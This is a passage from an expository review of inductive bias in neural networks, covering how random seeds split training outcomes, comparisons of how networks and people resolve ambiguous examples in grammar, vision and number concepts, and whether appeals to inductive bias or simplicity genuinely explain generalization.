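Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, examined how the training data affect the odds of learning each rule. They trained networks on the question-formation task, using 50 seeds for each dataset. The training questions always fitted both MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN, but the researchers varied the statements that the networks practiced repeating. When none of these statements had a relative clause on the subject, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", all 50 runs learned MOVE-FIRST. When all of them had one, the runs strongly favored MOVE-MAIN. Every run was perfect on ordinary test questions.

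With a mixture of statements, different seeds led to different rules, and some runs never settled on one. The researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps on questions that separate the rules and averaged the size of the changes:

(1/T) Σ |accuracy at test t − accuracy at test t − 1|

Here T is the number of tests. A run that stays at 100% scores 0, and one that alternates between 20% and 80% scores 0.6. Stable runs in this experiment always ended at 0% or 100%, which means each consistently followed one rule. In unstable runs, accuracy kept swinging even though accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady, so the rule the finished network follows depends partly on the step at which the developer happens to stop training.

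The variety of the statements also mattered. When all the statements had a relative clause on the subject but used fewer than five sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks applied MOVE-MAIN only to structures they had seen. With between five and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned MOVE-MAIN. Qin and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends most on chance when the data are intermediate and favor neither memorization nor a single rule. More varied data can therefore make the outcome depend less on the seed, even if no training question distinguishes the rules.

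### Averages that hide two groups

If each run follows one rule or the other, the average across runs describes few of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 networks for each version of the question-formation task. When 10% of the statements had a relative clause on the subject, the runs split into a group at 0% and a group between 80% and 100%. When 90% did, most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some were still at 0%. Three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, so few of them followed either rule consistently.

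The same pattern can make gradual progress look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

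They also found two groups of runs in a pretrained language model. They replaced part of the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, 80 times, and continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs still failed while others did at least as well as guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 did roughly as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10%. This experiment tests whether a model acquires a skill, so it is weaker evidence about which rule a network learns when several fit equally well.

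### Agreement between larger models

The larger Qwen model depended less on luck, and full pretraining runs provide similar evidence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the predictions became more alike as the models learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as the models began to use context, although each model was getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models' did not. The final models agreed well on frequent words but could differ more on rare words than they had before training began.

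In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs from the same model family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training followed a very similar course in almost all of them, and only two runs had unusual final accuracy. But the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for small models. The largest models had only 410 million parameters, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

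### Bias as a distribution

Chance may not be a rival to inductive bias at all. Fehlauer and colleagues treat the architecture and the optimization process as defining a probability distribution over trained models, from which each seed draws one. The same idea applies to functions. For a training procedure and a dataset D, let

P(f | D) = the share of seeds for which training on D produces f

This distribution resembles the prior over functions, except that it describes networks after training. The training procedure's inductive bias is then the whole distribution, and a single network is one sample from it. The bias is strong when nearly all the probability is on functions that behave alike, and it weakens as the probability spreads to functions that behave differently.

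The experiments are better described as a distribution of outcomes than as a contest between bias and chance. This explains how the BERT runs could vary so much and still tend to judge by shared words, and how Qin and colleagues could change the odds without giving the networks any question that separates the rules. The distribution depends on choices developers make, including the scale of the random starting weights, so it is a property of the procedure rather than of luck.

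But a distribution doesn't fully explain what one network does. If a procedure leads to the nesting rule in 99% of runs, its bias explains well why a particular network learned that rule. If the figure is 50%, the bias explains why the network learned one of the two rules, but not which one. Only the seed explains that, and nobody can generally tell what a given seed will lead to without running the training. If the seed is counted as part of the procedure, the bias determines everything, but it wouldn't help predict a run with a different seed.

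### One run and twenty runs

Suppose a procedure produces the nesting rule in 70% of runs and the equal-count rule in 30%. A researcher who doesn't know these figures trains some networks and checks which rule each one follows.

| Number of runs | Chance that the equal-count rule never appears | Chance that more than half the runs follow the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 78% |
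| 5 | 17% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 95% |

A single run shows that the procedure can produce one rule but not whether it can produce another, and three times in ten that rule is the less common one. Twenty runs will almost certainly reveal both rules, but they measure the odds only roughly. If 14 of the 20 follow the nesting rule, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true share extends from about 48% to 85%. A rarer rule that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

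Comparisons between procedures are even less reliable. Suppose a researcher trains one network with each of two architectures, and both have the same 70% and 30% odds. The two networks will follow different rules with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

The researcher might then credit the architecture with a difference that came entirely from the seeds.

Training many networks and taking a majority vote would remove most of the randomness, but the vote would nearly always follow the more common rule, whether or not that rule is right. D'Amour and colleagues similarly argue that if some models generalize badly, averaging them all may do worse on stress tests than using one carefully chosen model.

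### Claims based on one trained model

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test describes the particular model tested, not its architecture or learning algorithm. This is no problem for someone who wants to use that model, because the seed behind its behavior doesn't matter to them. But a developer who retrains the model with the same recipe needs to test it again, because the earlier results may not hold even if the ordinary score is unchanged.

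Showing that some part of the recipe caused the behavior requires several runs, because a single run can easily mislead. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examines whether language models learn faster if they first train on an artificial language. The researchers ran each setup three times, and in some setups the extra stage helped in one run and hurt in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a steadier benefit on general tasks, with gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have suggested either that the extra stage helped with grammar or that it hurt.

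Some behaviors vary much less than others across the same set of runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but two had an accuracy of about 76% and the third 68.7%. The researchers estimate that establishing an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model that many times, so evidence about how its recipe affects its behavior has to come mostly from smaller models or repeated fine-tuning.

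## Whether networks resolve ambiguity as people do

To compare people with networks, researchers give both the same ambiguous examples, then test them on items for which the candidate rules give different answers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes one such test. Suppose a learner sees a red circle called a "dax" and a blue triangle called a "fep", and must then name a red triangle. The color suggests "dax" and the shape suggests "fep". A third example, a blue circle called a "fep", shows that circles can be either, so the shortest rule that fits is that red things are daxes. A learner that looks for rules now calls the red triangle a dax, as people typically do. A learner that goes by similarity to remembered examples is still undecided, because the blue circle shares neither color nor shape with the red triangle.

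The examples don't prove the color rule, since "only red circles are daxes" fits them too. People who answer "dax" are showing a preference.

Most comparisons are less well controlled. An adult has decades of experience and a pretrained network has been trained on billions of words, so the same examples may leave different things open for each. If their answers differ, earlier learning may be the reason.

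### Grammar from scratch and after pretraining

Children learning English adopt MOVE-MAIN, the question rule based on sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues tested which network architectures also favor it when every training question fits both MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST. They combined three kinds of recurrent unit, the part that updates a network's memory after each word, with three attention settings, and trained each combination 100 times. Only two of the nine combinations favored MOVE-MAIN. In the median run, the GRU unit with one type of attention followed MOVE-MAIN on 78% of the sentences where the two rules differ. The LSTM unit with the same attention did so on 5%, although engineers often treat the two units as interchangeable.

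Part of the reason seems to be that a GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1. An LSTM's values can grow beyond that range, so it can use them to count words, which makes rules about word order easier to learn. When the researchers put the same limit on the LSTM, its score rose to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score to 54%.

A second task tested whether the GRU had a general preference for rules based on sentence structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", giving "swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", writes "swim". Every network that read the words in sequence nearly always used the nearest noun, so the GRU's success with questions must have had a narrower cause.

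One network, whose computation followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, passed both tests with scores of 99% and 94%. With trees of the wrong shape, its scores fell to 5% and 7%, and a sequential GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. The tree structure did not force the result, because the same kind of network learned MOVE-FIRST perfectly when the training questions followed that rule. But the researchers had to supply the trees, which children do not receive.

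Pretraining produces the same preference without trees. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained transformers on ambiguous question and passive tasks. In the passive task, "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" should become "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". A network that just moves the second noun to the front writes "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". The table shows how often each network moved the right word.

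| Network | Pretrained? | English questions | English passives | German questions | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 11% | 5% | 33% | 44% |
| Small transformer | No | 7% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| T5 | Yes | 87% | 100% | – | – |
| BART | Yes | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| mT5 (multilingual) | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART (multilingual) | Yes | 59% | 80% | 82% | 98% |

Versions of the pretrained models with randomized weights relied mainly on word order, so the architecture was not responsible. But Mueller and colleagues point out that the pretrained models had seen far more language than a child does. Questions that separate the two rules are rare in speech to children, but a collection of text that large would contain many of them even if they made up only a tiny share. The models may therefore have learned the structural rule from direct evidence, in which case they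 reach the same result as children without sharing their bias.

### A verb nobody has seen

A made-up word removes some of this earlier evidence. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models the verb "blorked" using only active sentences. In the first experiment, its subjects were always white things and its objects were always red things. No English verb works like this, so a learner can't treat "blorked" as a synonym of a familiar one. People dragged nouns into blanks in the sentences and learned from feedback, while the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same sentences. The test included passives such as "The … has always been blorked by the …", where the red thing has to come first.

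People were about as accurate on passives as on actives. All the models did reliably worse on passives, and the result was the same in a second experiment, where buildings blorked vehicles. In a third, people blorked drinks, as they might sip or gulp them. There, BERT did as well on passives as on actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives, but GPT-2 and some other models still did worse on them. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend a new verb by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, whereas people can rely on grammatical form alone.

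The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current chatbots. The researchers also excluded 16 of 56 people from the first experiment and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern, so the human results describe people who had already learned which nouns go where.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known comparison in vision uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these pictures and showed each for 0.3 seconds. People chose among 16 categories after being told that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers gave the same pictures to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than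 a million labeled photos. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either clue:

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

In ordinary photos, shape and texture usually agree, and texture alone is often enough to classify the photo. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the right ImageNet label in its top five for 70% of photos. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for classification. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, but the repainted photos removed the ambiguity, so this doesn't show that it would ever rely more on shape when both clues work.

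Several later studies question the measure itself. Shape bias is a ratio, so it ignores how often a network recognizes either the shape or the texture. A network that gives 90 shape answers and 10 texture answers to 100 pictures has a shape bias of 90%, and so does one that gives 9 shape answers, 1 texture answer and 90 wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) raises this problem and adds that many of the pictures are hard for both people and networks to recognize. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background and left it on the object. This change alone raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylized pictures does, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognizes shapes better.

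In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or color and measured how much people and networks depended on each, rather than using conflicting clues. They found that CNNs rely mostly on local shape features and have no inherent bias toward texture. Modern architectures and training methods considerably reduce the reliance on local features. CNNs may therefore differ from people more in whether they use small parts or whole objects than in whether they use texture or shape.

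### Newer vision models

Newer models often score closer to people on the original test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the closest match to human shape preference up to that time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found higher scores in smaller models built to generate images, which can classify a picture by finding the label that best accounts for it. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people. The training objective seems to matter. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), shape bias rose steadily to nearly 70% as the researchers gave more weight to modeling the images and less to classifying them.

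*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift toward shape when language guides the training of a vision network. But joining a vision network to a larger language model doesn't reliably have this effect. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between the size of the language model and shape bias, and OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape-bias scores in the study.

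A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a model sees objects as people do. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people match an object covered by a cloth to one of two uncovered objects. In one case, 97% of 29 people correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine runs out of ten. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. The models relied on the shape of the cloth, while people worked out what must be under it. The researchers picked this case for its large disagreement, so it isn't typical.

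### The number game

In the number game, a person sees a few numbers produced by a hidden rule and judges which other numbers belong with them. A person shown 10 might think of multiples of ten, even numbers or numbers close to 10. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. It also compared both with a Bayesian model that gives each hypothesis a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

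The model treats the examples as random draws from the concept, so a concept with k members gives n examples a probability of 1/kⁿ. For the examples 2 and 8, "powers of two from 2 to 64" has six members and gives 1/36, while "even numbers up to 100" has 50 members and gives 1/2,500. The examples are therefore about 69 times as likely under the narrower concept. Like Solomonoff induction, the model then predicts with a weighted average over all the hypotheses rather than choosing one.

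The Bayesian model described people fairly well. People combined mathematical rules with closeness between numbers and generalized even from a single number. Given one number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, and it needed about four examples to fit the model as well as people did. The version of the model that fitted o1-mini best, and people worst, had no prior probabilities and used only the single hypothesis that made the examples most probable. With one example, that hypothesis includes only the number itself.

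Newer models can also rely on a single rule. In another case that Wu and colleagues chose for its large disagreement, the examples are 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether 41 is likely to come next. Only two of 11 people answered yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes in every run because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have taken into account that the examples were all in the teens and thirties.

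### A comparison across 258 experiments

To measure how alike people and models are overall, which single cases like these can't show, Wu and colleagues converted 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured agreement by R², the squared correlation between the average answers of people and models, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together.

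| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People compared with other people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Noisy human data don't explain the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also don't seem to differ from people because they are better at the tasks. Most of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people scored 79% and Gemini 73%, and the difference was not significant.

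The models also varied less than people. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 showed 72% as much variation as a group of people, Gemini 38% and Claude Opus 10%. A model can match the average human answer to a question without reproducing how much people disagree about it.

### Training a network to share human preferences

Some researchers try to give networks human-like preferences directly through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

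Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, began by measuring how people learn an invented language whose words stand for colored circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three circles of the color that "wif" stands for. After studying 14 examples, people gave exactly the right output for 80.7% of new instructions. In 24.4% of their errors, they translated each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a color too. Other people guessed the meanings of such instructions without seeing any examples. Of these 29 people, 62% used one circle per word, 79% kept the circles in the order of the words, and 93% gave every instruction a different meaning.

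Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on a series of tasks, each with a new, randomly generated grammar. The study examples were part of the input, so the network had to learn each grammar without changing its weights. On the test that people took, it was right in 82.4% of samples and made some of the same kinds of errors as people, although in 56.3% of its errors it produced one circle for each word. A second network, trained on people's guesses, gave the most common human pattern in 65% of samples.

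These networks were trained to have human preferences. Some of the first one's training answers contained the errors people make, at about the rate people make them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can acquire such preferences, which some critics of neural networks had doubted, but it doesn't explain how people acquire them. Other human habits can appear without anyone training for them. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained by meta-learning did better, as people do, when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

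McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted to instill a preference that they could write down in advance. They used artificial languages defined by short rules, such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows AB, ABAB and so on. Languages with simpler definitions were more probable. Training repeated three steps:

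1. Draw a language at random and generate strings from it.
2. Train a copy of the network on some of the strings and test it on others.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors.

The researchers then tested the network on 56 languages kept out of this process. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the purpose, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program. On 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the process lowered perplexity only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.67. The benefit was larger with less data, as expected of an inductive bias, and the network also handled repeated structures better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

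Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the network acquired only a good starting point, not a Bayesian prior, and stayed near that point because the later training was short. When they trained it for longer, its errors on new strings increased. They also tested it on strings of n As followed by n Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, it scored perfectly on the original measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it stopped ending the strings correctly once n passed 38, whereas a learner with the right rule could continue indefinitely. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) suggests that such networks acquire reusable parts, such as counters, instead of a preference for simplicity.

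Starting weights that make a network favor certain languages are an inductive bias, even if they are not a Bayesian prior. But Well and colleagues found that this bias is weaker than the one the researchers set out to copy, and that further training can undo its benefits.

### Scale, hidden differences and learning history

Greater size and more human data may not be enough to make networks resolve ambiguity as people do. Pretraining led networks to the structural grammar rule, and Wu and colleagues found that larger open models agreed with people more. But agreement rose much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding, and among open models of the same size, newer ones fitted people no better on text or images, to within statistical error. Training on human answers does not reliably improve the fit either. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments,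 had an R² of 0.42 on text, below the 0.48 of the ordinary chat version. The method works better on a narrower task, where *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports a close fit to people's answers.

A more skeptical view is that networks and people often reach the same answers by different rules. Some of the models that handled "blorked" correctly with people and drinks failed with white and red things, and the network with a perfect score on frequent strings could not count. These differences appeared only when researchers removed a clue or tested beyond the usual range. A high score on one set of test items is therefore weak evidence that a network follows the same rule as people, though in some cases it may.

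People may also differ from networks mainly because they learned from different experience. Children hear a sentence's intonation and see what it is about, and McCoy and colleagues accept that with such data a more general bias might be enough to learn the structural rule. In vision, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks come to rely on shape when their training imitates the development of human sight. Changing the learning history and observing the effect, as in this experiment, is the right way to test whether experience explains the difference.

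Wilson and Frank draw the opposite conclusion from their results. They argue that people almost always encounter words together with their meanings, so experience gives them little reason to develop rules based on form alone, and the ability to form such rules may be partly innate. But their participants were adults who had heard many pairs of active and passive sentences and could have learned the connection between the two forms from those. Testing young children would be more informative.

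### Human answers as a standard

When people disagree, it is unclear which human answers a network should match. With no examples to guide them, 17 of Lake and Baroni's 29 participants gave responses that fitted all three common preferences. A network that always gave the majority response would match the most common human answer but not the variation between people. Whether it succeeded would depend on the aim, which could be to give the most common answer, to reproduce the range of answers or to get the answer right.

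People also make mistakes, and a network that copies those mistakes may be a better psychological model but a worse tool. Someone who wants instructions carried out would prefer the version of Lake and Baroni's network that learned only from correct answers. In other cases it is hard to say whether the people or the network are mistaken. Wu and colleagues describe a question in which Fred says that a new laptop cost $51. People put only about 19% of their probability on that exact price and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000, apparently because $51 is implausible for a new laptop. Gemini put 100% on $51. People were probably using sensible background knowledge, but the laptop may really have cost $51.

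Copying a human preference can still improve a network's performance. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary and repainted photos and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones, its ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%, and it became better at locating objects. Training on repainted photos alone gave a strong shape bias but only 60.2% accuracy. The human preference for shape may not suit other kinds of picture. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture and those for medical images more on color, perhaps because that is where the useful information is.

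Agreement among people settles questions of grammar, because the rules of English are whatever its speakers follow. It doesn't settle a diagnosis, because whether a mole is harmless doesn't depend on what most people would say about its photograph.

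## Whether inductive bias explains or only names the gap

In the last scene of Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), the examiners in a mock medical examination ask a student why opium makes people sleep. The student answers that it has a sleep-inducing power, and the examiners are delighted.

Many appeals to inductive bias are open to the same complaint, that they name a behavior without explaining it. Suppose a network learns MOVE-FIRST from questions that fit MOVE-MAIN just as well. Saying that it did so "because of its inductive bias" means, by definition, only that it learned MOVE-FIRST because of whatever led it to learn MOVE-FIRST. The same statement would have been true if it had learned MOVE-MAIN, so no experiment could show it to be wrong.

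A definition of inductive bias is easy to mistake for an explanation. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) asks how we can justify inferring what we have not observed from what we have, and credits Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias with formalizing the answer. But knowing that every learner needs a bias doesn't tell us which bias a particular network has, or whether that bias suits the problems people give the network.

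### When "simple" adds nothing

The claim that a network prefers simple functions can be just as empty, because a researcher can recast any preference as a preference for simplicity by giving the shortest codes to whatever the learner favors. Suppose 90% of training runs learn f and 10% learn g. If the researcher gives f the shorter code for that reason and then says that training favors the simpler function, the researcher is only restating the counts. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" appears to be a "catch-all term" for any preference we have.

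Pakman and colleagues raise a similar worry about the volume hypothesis. For networks drawn at random, saying that they generalize because most networks that fit the data generalize comes close to restating the result. The claim is also incomplete because generalization depends on the test inputs as well as the training set, so the volume of networks that generalize well differs with the source of test inputs.

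Pakman and colleagues think simplicity bias is a better starting point, because a network's setup gives every function a definite probability. They are right about the probabilities, but calling the probable functions "simple" adds information only if the researcher chose the measure of simplicity before finding out which functions were probable.

### Why f rather than g

The best defense of the term "inductive bias" starts from the fact that most explanations are contrastive, which means they explain why one thing happened rather than another. In the arithmetic example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and guesses that f(x) = x. The data explain why it chose this function over the one that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, because rounding down gives 0 at x = 4. But a cubic can also pass through all three points, so the explanation for why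 the learner chose f(x) = x over that cubic must lie in the learner.

The task and data therefore explain why a network fits its training examples, and its bias explains why it computes f rather than g. On this view, even the bare phrase "because of its inductive bias" has some content, since it implies that the training data did not determine which function the network computes. The student's answer about opium similarly implies that the dark room was not the only reason the patients fell asleep. But neither answer explains much. To explain why a network computes f rather than g, we need to identify something that favors f and describe it without mentioning that the network computes f.

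Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that this is possible. Many people think of an inductive bias as a restriction on which functions a learner can compute. Wilson prefers what he calls soft inductive biases, which leave every function available but favor some over others. His example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that rises with the power:

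Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. Suppose the polynomial can go up to x³ and has to pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Then x, x² and x³ all fit, as do infinitely many mixtures of them. With γ = 2, the mixture with the smallest penalty is (4x + 2x² + x³)/7, which gives about 3.43 at x = 2. With γ = 100, the best mixture is almost a straight line and gives about 2.02 at the same point. This preference is an inductive bias in the full sense and has definite content, because anyone can read it from the formula before seeing the data, work out what it predicts, and change it.

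### File size as a measure of simplicity

Ordinary networks don't come with such a formula, so Wilson measures their simplicity by how small a file they compress to. The measure matters because of a bound on the error a network makes on new inputs from the training source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and P is the weight the researcher gave to the network's function before seeing them. A standard choice for P is about 2⁻ᶜ for a function that compresses to C bits. Suppose a network labels 50,000 training images perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error on new images is then at most about 24%. If it compresses only to 100,000 bytes, the bound is above 100% and so useless. Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% for a real network with millions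 of parameters, trained on a standard collection of small color photos.

This avoids the circularity, since a researcher can measure a file without knowing how the network does on new images. It explains why a network that fits and compresses well also does well on inputs from the same source, but not why training finds such networks. Wilson suggests some reasons why larger networks compress better after training, but calls the question open. The bound also doesn't help with the choice between f and g off-distribution, because it covers only inputs from the original source.

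### Four tests

Medicine now has a better answer to the examiners' question. Opium contains morphine, which acts on particular receptors in the brain. A chemist can measure the morphine in a sample without giving it to anyone and predict how strong its effect will be. A doctor can block the effect with another drug, naloxone, and the same account covers other drugs that act on those receptors. An explanation by inductive bias should meet similar standards:

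1. Researchers can measure the bias independently of the behavior it should explain.
2. It predicts cases they have not yet examined.
3. Changing it changes the outcome in the expected way.
4. It holds across a range of tasks.

Independent measurement matters because a network's design can be a poor guide to its behavior. Wilson notes that trained vision transformers can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do, although only the convolutional networks have this consistency built in. Predicting behavior isn't enough to explain it, either. An attention pattern helped predict which bracket rule a transformer would follow on new strings, but interfering with attention did not always change the behavior as expected.

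The table applies the tests to one example each from architecture, the optimizer and pretraining. In the pretraining example, researchers used a system prompt's distance from the default persona to predict how far a fine-tuned behavior would spread.

| Test | Random networks' preference for simple functions | SGD's tendency to learn strong clues first | Distance from the default persona |
|---|---|---|---|
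| Independent measure | Yes, before training | Only in simplified networks | Yes, before fine-tuning |
| New predictions | Complexity of the learned function | Which optimizer does better, if the strength of each clue is known | How narrow a behavior will be, roughly |
| Effect of changing it | Larger starting weights led to more complex functions | Switching to Muon changed which clue mattered more | Reducing it helped a lot for two behaviors and little for a third |
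| Range of tasks | Mostly functions of seven bits, with some support from images | Small tasks; one effect disappeared with standard components | Four behaviors in two models |

The first example does best on these tests, but it is also the furthest from current language models. All three are still much better than simply citing inductive bias, because each could have been proved wrong. For instance, larger starting weights might have made no difference. All three are weakest on the fourth test, and larger studies show that this test is hard to pass.

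### Forty measures of complexity

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, and sometimes its training data, that should be lower for networks that generalize better. In the main experiment, the researchers varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and optimizer, with three values for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They aimed to train every network to the same low loss.

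They then checked whether each measure ranked pairs of networks correctly by their generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The score is

(pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked incorrectly) / all pairs

so 0 is what guessing would give, and 0.5 means that the measure ranked 75% of the pairs correctly.

A measure can score well just by reflecting depth, because depth affects both the generalization gap and many of the measures. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure would score 0.362 if it captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this stricter score, depth alone gets 0.11.

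| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each parameter | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Depth alone | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness reflects how small a change to the parameters can spoil the fit to the training data. The path norm combines the strengths of all the paths from the network's inputs to its outputs. The spectral bound depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, and it comes from a proven theorem about test error. Yet the spectral bound ranked about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound far above the actual error doesn't have to rise and fall with it. The spectral bound is therefore precise and independently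 measured, but it doesn't explain the result.

Sharpness did much better, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a good average can hide serious failures. A measure that is always right about nine changes and always wrong about a tenth has an average error of only 10%. They therefore judged 24 measures by their worst case. For each change in a single setting, such as adding a layer, they trained ten networks without the change and ten with it, and recorded how often each measure was wrong about whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink.

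Each of the 24 measures had at least one change for which it was wrong every time. One measure related to sharpness worked well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Most of the measures did reliably predict the effect of more training data. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. A researcher's essay from about 2022, *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, concluded that the quantities proposed as causes of generalization "all break under some experimental condition".

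### How general an explanation has to be

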